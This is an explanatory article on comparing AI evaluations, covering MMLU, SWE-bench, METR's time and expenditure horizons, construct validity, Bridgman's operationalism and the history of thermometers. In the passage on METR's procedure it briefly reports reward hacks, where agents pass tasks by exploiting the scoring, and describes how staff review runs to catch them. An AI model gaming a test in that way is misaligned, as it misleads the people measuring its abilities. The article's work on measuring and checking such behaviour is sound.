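# Comparing AI evaluations when a new test measures something different

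## Benchmark scores, agent tests and what each reports

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluation regime consists of the tasks, how the system is set up to attempt them, how the results are scored and the number reported. For most of the history of language models, that number was the percentage of a fixed set of questions that a model answered correctly. Since 2025, much of the attention has gone to the time horizon, which METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, estimates for leading models. A time horizon is roughly how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system completes in half of its attempts.

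Readers now meet both kinds of number for similar systems. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, according to the journalist Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. For Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI company Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours. Suppose, then, that a system scores 90% on the old test and has a 12-hour horizon on the new one. The second figure might confirm the first, correct it or have nothing to do with it, and the numbers alone do not settle which. (Twelve hours serves here as an example and is no longer the frontier: Anthropic has since brought out stronger models, among them Claude Mythos Preview and Fable 5.)

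### Fixed questions: MMLU

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a fixed-question benchmark, meaning a set of questions with known answers, scored by percent correct. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that students gathered the 15,908 questions by hand from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US Medical Licensing Examination. The questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law, and each has four answer options. One medical question gives a patient's blood results after thyroid surgery and asks which of four blood vessels, if damaged, would explain them.

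In the original procedure, the prompt names the subject, shows up to five solved examples, gives the question and ends with "Answer:". The model assigns a probability to each of the letters A to D, and the most likely letter counts as its answer. The score is the share of answers that match the answer key. The model has no tools and takes a single step per question.

Random guessing on MMLU yields 25%, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, reached 34.5%. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated 89.8% for experts, but that figure is less precise than it looks. They used the 95th percentile of real exam candidates where they had it and made an educated guess where they did not. The estimate also combines top candidates from many different exams, so probably no single person could match a system that scores 90%. The average also hides large differences between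 subjects. GPT-3, the strongest general model of 2020, scored 43.9% overall, but 69% on US foreign policy and 26% on college chemistry, which is about the same as guessing.

Scores then climbed quickly. Lee lists 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and puts the practical ceiling near 93% because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. The test is now saturated, meaning that the leading systems score too close to the top for it to separate them. Lee thinks the remaining differences could be random noise. That may be right, but the test set has 14,079 questions, so chance in which questions were included would move a 90% score by only about half a percentage point either way. Most of the noise would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the faulty questions or from differences in prompting. AI companies have stopped reporting the score.

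Saturation was one reason the field moved to other kinds of test, and it had happened before MMLU. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU partly because models had passed human level on GLUE, a language test from 2018, within a year, and had nearly matched people on its harder successor about as fast. The usual remedy was a harder set of questions. When Humanity's Last Exam, a successor to MMLU, appeared in early 2025, the best model scored 13.4%, while scores on MMLU were around 90%. The new questions were plainly harder, but these percentages don't measure how much harder.

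The other reason was that percentages are hard to translate into practical ability. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced METR's time horizon, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) complained that benchmark tasks are often artificial, and that benchmark makers often choose items that current models fail, which skews comparisons with people. A law firm that learns that a system answers 90% of professional law questions correctly still does not know which work it could hand over.

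### Real software issues: SWE-bench

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is halfway between a question set and a test of agents. Its items come from GitHub, where programmers keep and discuss shared code. A GitHub user who finds a fault or wants a feature opens an "issue". A programmer with a fix submits a "pull request", which the project's maintainers may merge into the code. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and selected those that had been merged, resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests before and after applying each fix, and kept the 2,294 cases in which at least one test went from failing to passing.

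For each case, the model is given the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a snapshot of the project, which averages 438,000 lines of code. It must produce a patch, a file of edits. The human fixes change only about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit. A case counts as resolved if the patch applies and all the associated tests pass. These include the tests that failed before the human fix and passed after it, and typically about 50 more that check whether the rest of the program still works. The patch does not have to match the human fix.

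SWE-bench's items and scoring are much closer to a programmer's job than anything in MMLU, though its scores are still percentages. SWE-bench also shows how much a score can depend on the set-up around the model. The models of 2023 could not read 438,000 lines of code at once, so Jimenez and colleagues used a search program to pick out files for them. The best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues with those files. It resolved 4.8% of the same issues, under the same tests, when the researchers instead supplied the files that the human programmer had edited.

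Some of the unit tests in SWE-bench were so specific that they could reject a sound fix, and some of the issues were too vague to work from. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) says these faults led OpenAI and the SWE-bench team to produce a cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified. Claude Mythos has since scored 93.9% on that version, so scores there also have little room to rise.

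### One long task, from instructions to score

In an agentic evaluation, an AI system uses tools to act over many steps in an environment, and its score depends on the outcome. One of METR's tasks is to speed up a Python program that tests trading decisions on past data. The agent must write custom code for graphics processors, preserve all the program's functions and aim to make it 30 times as fast. Kwa and colleagues put the time a human needs for this task at eight hours.

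A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, METR's staff combine it with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and runs the loop in which it acts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the staff first try the agent on a small development set of tasks, where they choose a suitable scaffold and fix faults that would make the agent fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. They start on the larger test set only after that.

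In a test run, the agent has the task's files and instructions, generally the same instructions METR gave human contractors. The model writes an action, such as a command to open a file. The scaffold executes the command and adds the output to the record the model reads before its next action. On the trading task, an agent would typically read the code, look for the slow parts, rewrite one, time the result and try again, perhaps over dozens of rounds. The run ends when the agent submits its work or reaches its limit on time or tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

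*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) showed that, on a set of short programming problems, calling the same model several times could beat more elaborate agents at a much lower cost. An agent's score therefore means little without the budget used to get it.

A program scores the result. For some tasks the score is on a scale, and the researchers count it as a success if it reaches a human-level threshold, often the target the human contractors worked towards. METR runs each task six times independently, about 1,000 runs in all, because an agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

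The staff then look for reward hacks, which are runs where the agent passed by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and several people review them. The staff also check whether the agent had enough tokens, because a failure caused by too few tokens is weak evidence about ability. All this takes at least a week or two.

The test produces a success rate for each task. METR fits a curve relating these rates to how long the tasks take people, then reports the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. The 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 are therefore hours of human work. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can complete.

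### Four regimes side by side

Some organisations measure AI in people's actual jobs instead of using test suites. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for coding agents on the company's own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person an estimated two to four hours, success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that, in OpenAI's data up to July, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those successes were achieved by a person and an agent together, which makes it harder to say what system is being tested.

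Other studies of work report a change in speed. In a randomized trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on their own projects when they used AI tools from early 2025, which are now long out of date. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), is between a test and a study of real work. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, with help from either Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level the others reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

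| Regime | Item | System tested | Scoring | Unit | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed questions (MMLU) | Question with four options | Model alone | Match with an answer key | Percentage correct | 34.5% for non-specialists; an estimated 89.8% for experts |
| SWE-bench | Real software issue and its codebase | Model with a search program, or an agent | Unit tests | Percentage of issues resolved | The fix that maintainers merged; no human success rate |
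| Time horizon | Self-contained task in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, from seconds to about 30 hours long | Model with scaffold | Automatic, with a threshold for success and a review for reward hacks | Human time at 50% or 80% predicted success | Completion times of skilled contractors, or estimates |
| AI in actual work | Task from someone's job | Agent with the people who direct it | Estimated success, or time taken | Success rate by task length, or change in speed | Estimated human time, or people working without AI or with an older model |

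The MMLU and time horizon rows differ in every column. A 90% MMLU score comes from a model picking lettered answers, while a 12-hour time horizon comes from a model with a scaffold writing and running code. The horizon therefore cannot correct the score the way repeating the same test could. Both results may still reflect a common underlying ability if systems that do better on one test also tend to do better on the other, but checking this requires results from systems that took both.

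### Terms for judging a score

A test's construct is the property its makers want to measure. MMLU's construct is broad knowledge and the ability to apply it, and SWE-bench's is skill at resolving software issues. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that property. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, distinguish construct validity (whether the measure captures the intended concept) from content validity (whether it covers the concept's full scope) and predictive validity (whether it predicts performance in the real world). A test can have one kind of validity and lack another. For example, high marks on medical exam questions could be good evidence of medical knowledge but poor evidence of how a system would do on a hospital ward.

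Reliability is how consistently a test gives the same result when repeated. In January, METR (2026) published a check of this from when it moved its tasks from its own software to Inspect, a widely used framework. On the same tasks, the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78 minutes, and the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. A reliable test is not necessarily valid. MMLU's original scoring should give nearly the same percentage every time, regardless of how well that percentage indicates practical ability.

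A confidence interval is a range around an estimate that shows how far chance could have moved it. METR redraws its tasks and runs at random thousands of times, recalculates the horizon each time and reports the range that contains 95% of the results. Cotra (2026), of METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that this range went from 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, so the "12 hours" in the example could be less than one working day or more than a week and a half of full-time work. The interval accounts for chance in the tasks and runs but not for errors in the human times. Such errors are a real concern for long tasks, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite.

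The width of that interval is a symptom of saturation. A model that solves some of the hardest tasks in METR's test leaves too few failures to set an upper limit, whereas saturation on MMLU bunches the leading scores together. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that one task more or fewer could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6 to something like eight or 20 hours. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its suite gives unreliable measurements above 16 hours.

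In November 2026 METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Horizons from the original and enlarged suites are expressed in the same unit, but whether they measure the same thing is again an open question.

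## Writing down what the new test changes

Comparing units is not enough to tell whether two tests measure the same property, so it is safer to first describe the old and new tests under the same seven headings, then compare scores. The table does this for SWE-bench Verified (the cleaned-up set of real software issues) and METR's 50% time horizon.

| Heading | SWE-bench Verified | 50% time horizon | Changed? |
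|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Skill at resolving software issues | Ability to carry a long task through to the end | Yes |
| Population of tasks | Real issues from popular Python projects, minus faulty ones | 228 self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity | Yes |
| System under test | Model with scaffold | Model with scaffold | No |
| Tools and budget | Chosen by whoever runs the test | Chosen by METR, which checks that the agent had enough tokens | Partly |
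| Scoring rule | Pass or fail, by unit tests | Pass or fail, by program, with a review for reward hacks | Partly |
| Unit | Percentage of issues resolved | Human time at 50% predicted success | Yes |
| Human reference | The fix that maintainers merged | Time that skilled people took, or an estimate of it | Yes |

The construct is the hardest line to fill in because it depends on what the test's makers intended. David Rein, one of the METR researchers behind the time horizon, explained their intention in the podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026). Most benchmarks get harder by asking questions that fewer people can answer. Models do very well on those questions but still fail at errands that most people can manage. METR therefore tries to remove the effect of expertise by timing people who already have the relevant background, so that tasks take longer because they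 have more steps. Rein thinks this gets closer to measuring "agency" but warns against over-claiming, since nobody has found a good way to count the steps.

The change of unit is more visible but may matter less. *How to game the METR plot* suggests that a horizon may add little information beyond accuracy. This is plausible for a fixed set of tasks, because METR calculates the horizon from the same successes and failures that determine accuracy, and a system that solves more tasks will usually get a longer horizon.

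The human reference, by contrast, has a large effect on the number. METR bases its task times on people's successful attempts. When ErnestScribbler (2026) also took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant of the analysis. This line therefore matters more to someone who wants to know what "12 hours" means than to someone who only wants the trend.

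Features that stay the same also matter, because the new test shares any weaknesses they cause. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: programs score the results, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce and mistakes are seldom punished. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no help in predicting whether AI will replace workers. Whether or not that is right, automatic scoring is no reason to prefer SWE-bench Verified, which uses it too.

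### Better measurement, wider range or a different construct

The filled-in table helps sort a change of test into one of three cases, which differ in how the old scores can be used.

A new test may measure the same construct better. SWE-bench Verified, for example, improved on SWE-bench by removing vague issues and unfair tests. Correcting the analysis can also improve the measurement. In March, METR (2026) discussed a mistake it had fixed in regularization, the part of its curve-fitting that discourages extreme values. The fix cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, though the models had not changed. When a test or analysis is improved in this way, the new number replaces the old one, and the difference is an estimate of the earlier error. The older systems also need rescoring, because comparing an uncorrected old result with a corrected new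 one mixes the effect of the correction with real progress.

A new test may instead cover a wider range of the same construct. METR describes Time Horizon 1.1, its January 2026 version, as the same method with a larger task suite. Old results remain usable in the old range if both versions agree where they overlap. They agree almost perfectly on the trend since 2019, for which METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days on both suites. For the trend since 2023, the estimate is 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this doesn't prove a break, but the versions agree less closely on the recent models that most readers care about.

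If the new test measures a different construct, as with MMLU and the time horizon, both results still hold and neither corrects the other. The move from SWE-bench Verified to the time horizon is also a change of construct if one accepts Rein's account of what METR is trying to measure. It is a smaller change than the move from MMLU, since SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon both use software tasks and let the model act.

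One release can contain more than one of these cases. METR's November update added much longer tasks, which could extend the range. Models also designed new AI evaluations for METR researchers to score. According to Newsroom America, the researchers found none of the designs useful, and models did worse than people at a second task, scoring philosophical arguments. The construct in both tasks is research judgment, and the evaluation designs are scored by human opinion instead of a program, so these results don't belong at the far end of the old horizon scale.

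The sorting also depends on what someone wants to claim. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves International Mathematical Olympiad problems. This is much better evidence that the system can solve textbook linear algebra questions than that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. Similarly, a 12-hour horizon is decent evidence about other self-contained software tasks of that length, but weaker evidence that a company could leave an agent alone with a day and a half of an engineer's work.

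### How a scaffold or budget can pass for ability

The middle lines of the table are easy to skip, and a change there can look exactly like a change in the model. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, a paper that first circulated in 2025, give a simple equation for this:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here φᵢ is the observed result on question i, and θᵢ is the model's ability on that question. s(xᵢ) is the shift caused by how the question is worded, r(h) is the shift caused by settings such as how randomly the model picks its words, and g(c) is the shift caused by context, such as standing instructions. The dots leave room for other shifts, such as one caused by a scaffold or a spending limit. Only the last term, εᵢ, is random error.

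Running the test more times averages out the random error but doesn't change the other terms, which are the same in every run. A narrow confidence interval therefore doesn't show that those terms are small.

Suppose an old model resolves 40% of a set of issues, and a new model with a new scaffold resolves 50%. The ten-point gain could come from the model, the scaffold or both. If the old model scores 47% with the new scaffold, the scaffold adds seven points for that model. A full comparison also requires running the new model with the old scaffold, because some models gain more from a good scaffold than others. The effect can be larger than in this example. Claude 2's score on SWE-bench more than doubled when researchers gave it the right files.

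Budgets raise a similar problem for the time horizon trend. If developers spend more and more on each run, some of the growth in horizons might reflect the spending. Redwood Research disputes that costs are getting out of hand, estimating that a task at a frontier model's 50% horizon costs roughly 3% of what a human would cost and that this share has not grown as models improved. This is a good answer to the worry that AI labour will become unaffordable. But the human cost grows as horizons lengthen, so a constant share of it still means spending more per task, and the estimate doesn't show how well newer models would do on the older models' budgets.

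### Bridgman's objection

Two of the three cases assume that different procedures can measure one property. The physicist Percy Bridgman had reason to doubt this from his own work. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang recounts in *Operationalism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2009) that Bridgman produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had before. All the known gauges failed at those pressures, so he had to devise a succession of new ones. In what sense did the new gauges still measure "pressure"?

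Bridgman's answer, published in 1927 and later known as operationalism, was that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. The standard example is length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the moon by timing light's trip there and back. Bridgman thought these were strictly two concepts and ought to have two names. Scientists could keep one name if both procedures gave the same result wherever both could be used, but he saw this as a practical convenience that didn't prove there was a single underlying property.

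Critics found two main faults with this. First, if the procedure defines the concept, the procedure can never be wrong, and it makes no sense to ask whether a test is valid. Second, almost any change in procedure would produce a new concept, so science would be split into endless separate concepts. The philosopher Carl Hempel thought this would defeat one of the aims of science, a simple and unified account of what we observe.

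Psychologists had many tests and few properties they could observe directly, so they needed a way to tell whether different tests measured the same thing. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a network of laws that connect it to other constructs and, at some point, to observations. Two different procedures measure the same thing if the network ties both to the same construct. Physicists speak of the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory because one theory covers both, even though no single instrument could measure them. The network must make predictions that could fail, and someone whose predictions keep failing has to give up the claim.

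Cronbach and Meehl also explained how people can come to trust a new measure over the one that first justified it. People accepted the mercury thermometer because it roughly agreed with how hot things felt. It then turned out to be far more regular than touch. Melting points, for example, hardly varied from sample to sample. Because of this regularity, people now trust the thermometer when the two disagree.

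### What thermometers had to agree on

Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, because their makers set them to, but disagreed in between. According to NYU lecture notes on Chang's book *Inventing Temperature*, when a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol thermometer read 44 and a water thermometer read 26. An operationalist could say that there were three kinds of temperature, but someone who believed in one real temperature had to say which liquid was right without a correct thermometer to check against.

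In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that a type of thermometer not give different values for the same situation. He found that air thermometers met this test better than their rivals. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* explains that Chang does not regard this as final proof, since one could always vary something else. At some point scientists had to judge that the agreement was good enough to build on. Chang calls this process, in which an imperfect standard helps to produce a better one, epistemic iteration.

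Extending the scale beyond the range of mercury was even harder. NYU's *Inventing Temperature* notes summarise two criteria from Chang for a new standard. Overlap requires its results to be consistent with the old standard's where both work, and conformity requires it to fit what people already know about the new range.

The potter Josiah Wedgwood's temperature scale shows why overlap alone is not enough. Mercury vaporised in the heat of his kilns, so in 1782 he built a scale based on how much pieces of clay shrank. He converted it to Fahrenheit using the expansion of silver, which overlapped with mercury at the low end and clay at the high end. This put silver's melting point at 4,717°F, while the modern figure is about 1,763°F. The chemist John Frederic Daniell objected that chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew silver melts soon after it glows bright red, so its melting point could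 not be more than four times as hot as red heat.

A stronger case came from low temperatures. In 1837 Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C, using an electrical thermometer that had been checked against an air thermometer. Six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of that. None of the methods had a secure foundation, but it would have been an odd coincidence for all of them to be wrong in the same way.

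### Both views applied to the time horizon

By Bridgman's standard, SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon measure different things, and the time horizon itself is more than one concept. One of METR's shortest tasks is to say which of several files probably contains a password. GPT-2, a model from 2019, could only continue a text. Rein could not recall exactly how METR scored GPT-2 on this task, but suggested that comparing the probabilities it gave to the file names would be reasonable. That method is useless for a task of several hours. The human completion times are also obtained differently, by measurement for shorter tasks and mostly by estimation for the longest ones.

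Bridgman called such places the joints in a concept, and they are the first places to look for problems. Taken literally, though, the rule is too strict to be useful. METR's move to the Inspect software would have created a new concept, as would every improvement to a scaffold, so no trend could last longer than a few months.

The alternative is to ask how much the instruments agree. Regnault's test gives a mixed result. METR's move to Inspect lowered one model's time horizon and raised another's. Chance may explain part of this, but changing the instrument seems to change the reading noticeably.

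Rein described a METR study that calculated time horizons on other benchmarks, using rougher estimates of how long the tasks take humans. On question-answering tests, such as the science questions of GPQA, the doubling times and even the horizons were similar to those on METR's own tasks. On OSWorld, where a system must click through ordinary computer programs, the doubling time was similar but the horizon was only a couple of minutes. Rein did not know why, though models were weaker at tasks that involve images. These results support treating the horizon as a single property for text-based technical work, but not as a general "length of task that AI can do".

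A common theory would help. One candidate comes from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suggested that an agent has a constant chance of a fatal error for each unit of time the task would take a human. Its success rate would then fall exponentially with task length, and a system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 3.9 hours. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of prediction because it can be proved wrong. Rein said that METR's own S-shaped curve fits the data better, but it is not obvious how much weight to give that when Ord's simpler theory fits nearly as well.

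Any theory that uses human time as a measure of difficulty also faces a problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and tasks that take them about 30. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. As with mercury and water thermometers, two scales can put systems in the same order but space them very differently.

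Bridgman's rule is a sensible default, so a new procedure should count as measuring a new construct until there is evidence to the contrary. The thermometer cases show what that evidence looks like. By that standard, there is a good case that Time Horizon 1.1 extends the original. No shared theory yet makes SWE-bench Verified and the time horizon two measures of the same thing.

### Starting from a theory of capability

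Jo and Wilson would prefer evaluators to define the construct before reporting anything. They point out that even a plain percentage assumes that every question is equally informative and every deviation from the true score is random. Item response theory instead assumes that a single ability (or a few) and the difficulty of each question together determine the chance of success. Other models from educational testing assume separate skills, and a question may require several of them together.

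The choice of analysis affects the results. Jo and Wilson tested seven small open models on eight language tasks, with several wordings of each question. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike, but one model with equal accuracy on two tasks received a lower ability estimate on the one with easier questions. In the skill-based analyses, estimates of social reasoning from the same answers rose markedly when the researchers added "world knowledge" as a separate skill, because they could then attribute some of the wrong answers to missing knowledge.

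They propose that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card" stating what a higher score should mean, how the tasks are structured, which sources of variation the evaluator held fixed or averaged over, and whether the conclusions hold under another plausible theory. The seven headings mostly cover what the testers did, and the card adds why that should count as measuring a capability.

One objection is that developers use benchmarks as engineering tools, and a crude score is good enough for that if it tends to rise when products improve. Jo and Wilson accept this use but object when people reuse the same score to make claims about general progress. Another objection is that predicting real outcomes matters more than naming hidden abilities. Jo and Wilson agree that prediction should be the final test, and argue that an explicit theory helps explain what went wrong when a prediction fails. I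 see a practical limit to the proposal. Since no theory is best for every purpose, two evaluators could fill in their cards honestly and still disagree.

### A second case: the expenditure horizon

In July, METR (2026) proposed a measure that is expressed as a budget. An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the amount of money for which the agent and a human would achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to make quick gains and then level off, while people improve at a steadier rate, so the agent achieves more than the human on budgets below the horizon and less on budgets above it. If agents no longer level off before people do, their curves of improvement against spending never cross and the horizon is undefined.

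METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Contestants set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. In an April note, METR (2026) explains that such contests are attractive because their history gives a rough idea of how much human effort each gain took.

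To estimate the cost of that effort, METR interviewed two leading contestants. They had spent about 140 hours on six records that together brought a 9.8% speed-up, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours behind every record from the code and discussions, then raised its estimates by 58% because they were lower than the contestants' own figures. METR used both approaches to reach a working figure of 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

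Six AI models then started from record 78, from March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 on its own running costs and on experiments on 32 graphics processors. METR reran their solutions many times to remove lucky results. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were $0. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300, including $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's horizon means that it had gained about 1.3% after spending $3,300, the same gain that $3,300 of human work would buy. All six models are old by now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* noted at the time that Fable 5 and Opus 5 were missing.

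Compared with the time horizon, only one of the seven lines stays broadly the same.

| Heading | Expenditure horizon on NanoGPT | Changed from the time horizon? |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Ability to keep improving a measured quantity | Yes |
| Population of tasks | One problem, from one starting point | Yes |
| System under test | Model with scaffold, without human help | No |
| Tools and budget | Many processors; all spending counted | Yes |
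| Scoring rule | Percentage speed-up, confirmed by reruns | Yes |
| Unit | Dollars | Yes |
| Human reference | Estimated cost of past improvements | Yes |

Continuous scoring has an advantage over pass-or-fail scoring because it distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt. But the horizons depend heavily on the estimate of what a 1% gain costs a human. If it costs $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 drops from $3,300 to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. At $1,000, the order of the two best models also reverses, with GPT-5.5 ahead at $160. The speed-ups are more stable, at about 1.5% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5 by the end of their runs. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% and 50% of those gains, respectively, and the dollar figures don't account for this.

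The scaffold also matters. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks its scaffold encouraged waste. It expects a cheaper scaffold would not change the horizons dramatically, because the agents had mostly stopped finding improvements. Training data could have the opposite effect and make the agents look more capable than they are. When METR started agents from a much older record, it found signs that they had already seen later solutions.

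Converting the dollars back into time does not give a figure comparable to the 12-hour horizon of Opus 4.6. At $150 an hour, $3,300 is 22 hours, but METR itself calls the conversion awkward because the agents spent most of their money on experiments. The 22 hours would also refer to one optimization problem, without the 50% chance of success used to define the horizon.

A better way to connect the two measures would be to calculate both on tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research tasks that take people about eight hours, using the same models and the same scaffold. That would provide the kind of overlap that Wedgwood tried to get from silver. METR says the expenditure horizon could also summarise results on existing benchmarks such as RE-Bench, and the time horizon suite already includes tasks from it, according to AXRP's interview with Rein.

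## Calculating a time horizon and reading its unit

METR calculates an AI system's time horizon from how long people take on each task in a suite and how often the system succeeds at it. Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, give an exact definition. Let p(t) be the system's average success rate on tasks that take people a time t, drawn from some population of tasks. If p(t) falls whenever t rises, each success rate q corresponds to exactly one task length, called the system's q-horizon. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p(t) is one half.

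A horizon therefore describes a system together with a population of tasks, and it only makes sense where longer tasks are harder for AI. This was true of METR's original suite. In the first version of their paper, Kwa and colleagues reported a correlation of −0.91 between the logarithm of the time a task takes humans and the models' average success on it. But on SWE-Lancer, a collection of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI observed that a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate, even though price should be a fair proxy for an engineer's hours. Thomas Kwa, who wrote about the limits of the horizon for METR in January, still doesn't know why the correlation is absent there.

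### Timing people

For the original suite of about 170 tasks, Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Contractors worked in the same computing environment as the agents. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid them bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other contractors. The shortest tasks take people only a few seconds, and the usual set-up can add another few seconds, so METR staff did those tasks in a web app built for accurate timing.

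A task's human time is the geometric mean of the completion times from successful attempts, which is an ordinary mean on a logarithmic scale. If three people finish in 30, 60 and 240 minutes, the ordinary mean is 110 minutes and the geometric mean is about 76. Completion times can differ several-fold between people, so a single slow contractor would dominate an ordinary mean. Kwa and colleagues also found that the geometric mean predicts AI success better. The choice has a modest effect on the result, as METR estimates that ordinary means would make the human times about 25% longer.

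Leaving out failed attempts is more debatable, because only 286 of the 558 attempts on the longer tasks succeeded. METR's David Rein told AXRP that a failure carries less information than a success. A contractor may never have used a particular tool, may get bored, or may give up early to move on to a task with a better chance of a bonus. But some people fail because the task is hard, and ignoring them makes the estimated human time too short. Kwa and colleagues expect this bias to be worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the contractors succeeded.

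Kwa and colleagues also calculated a time horizon for the contractors, using the same method as for AI. It came to about 1.5 hours, although METR paid them to spend up to eight hours on a task. Kwa and colleagues consider the figure artificially low because the contractors had an incentive to give up. Dividing Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 1.5 therefore doesn't show that the model is equivalent to eight engineers.

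For 29% of the 228 tasks in the January suite, METR had no valid set of successful human attempts, so it used an expert's estimate of the human time. For the machine learning tasks from RE-Bench, the human time is eight hours because people had a fixed eight hours to do as well as they could. An agent succeeds on these tasks if it reaches the average score of people who spent seven to nine hours.

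### Fitting the curve

The agent then attempts every task several times, eight in the original study and six now. METR learns much less from another six runs on an old task than from runs on six new ones, because a system mostly either can do a given task or can't. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if success depended only on a task's human time and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of runs by one system on one task would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure is 83%.

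METR's formula relates the probability of success, p, to the human time, t:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂(t)

The left side is the log-odds of success. A probability of 80% means odds of four to one, so the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.39. At 50%, the odds are even and the log-odds are zero. If t is in minutes, log₂(t) on the right side is the number of times one minute must double to reach t. So α is the log-odds on a one-minute task, and β is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles.

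A standard procedure, logistic regression, finds the α and β that best fit the system's successes and failures. METR gives each task a weight of 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so that nine crossword puzzles count as much as three unrelated tasks. To get a horizon, one puts in the desired probability q and solves for t:

t = 2^((α − ln(q / (1 − q))) / β)

For the 50% horizon this reduces to 2^(α/β).

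### A worked example

A hypothetical system with α = 4 and β = 0.6 has a 50% horizon of 2^(4/0.6), or about 102 minutes. Its 80% horizon is 2^((4 − 1.39)/0.6), or about 20 minutes. The same formula predicts its chance of success on tasks of any other length.

| Human time of the task | Log-odds of success | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4.00 | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 1.66 | 84% |
| 20 minutes | 1.41 | 80% |
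| 102 minutes | 0.00 | 50% |
| 8 hours | −1.34 | 21% |
| 30 hours | −2.49 | 8% |

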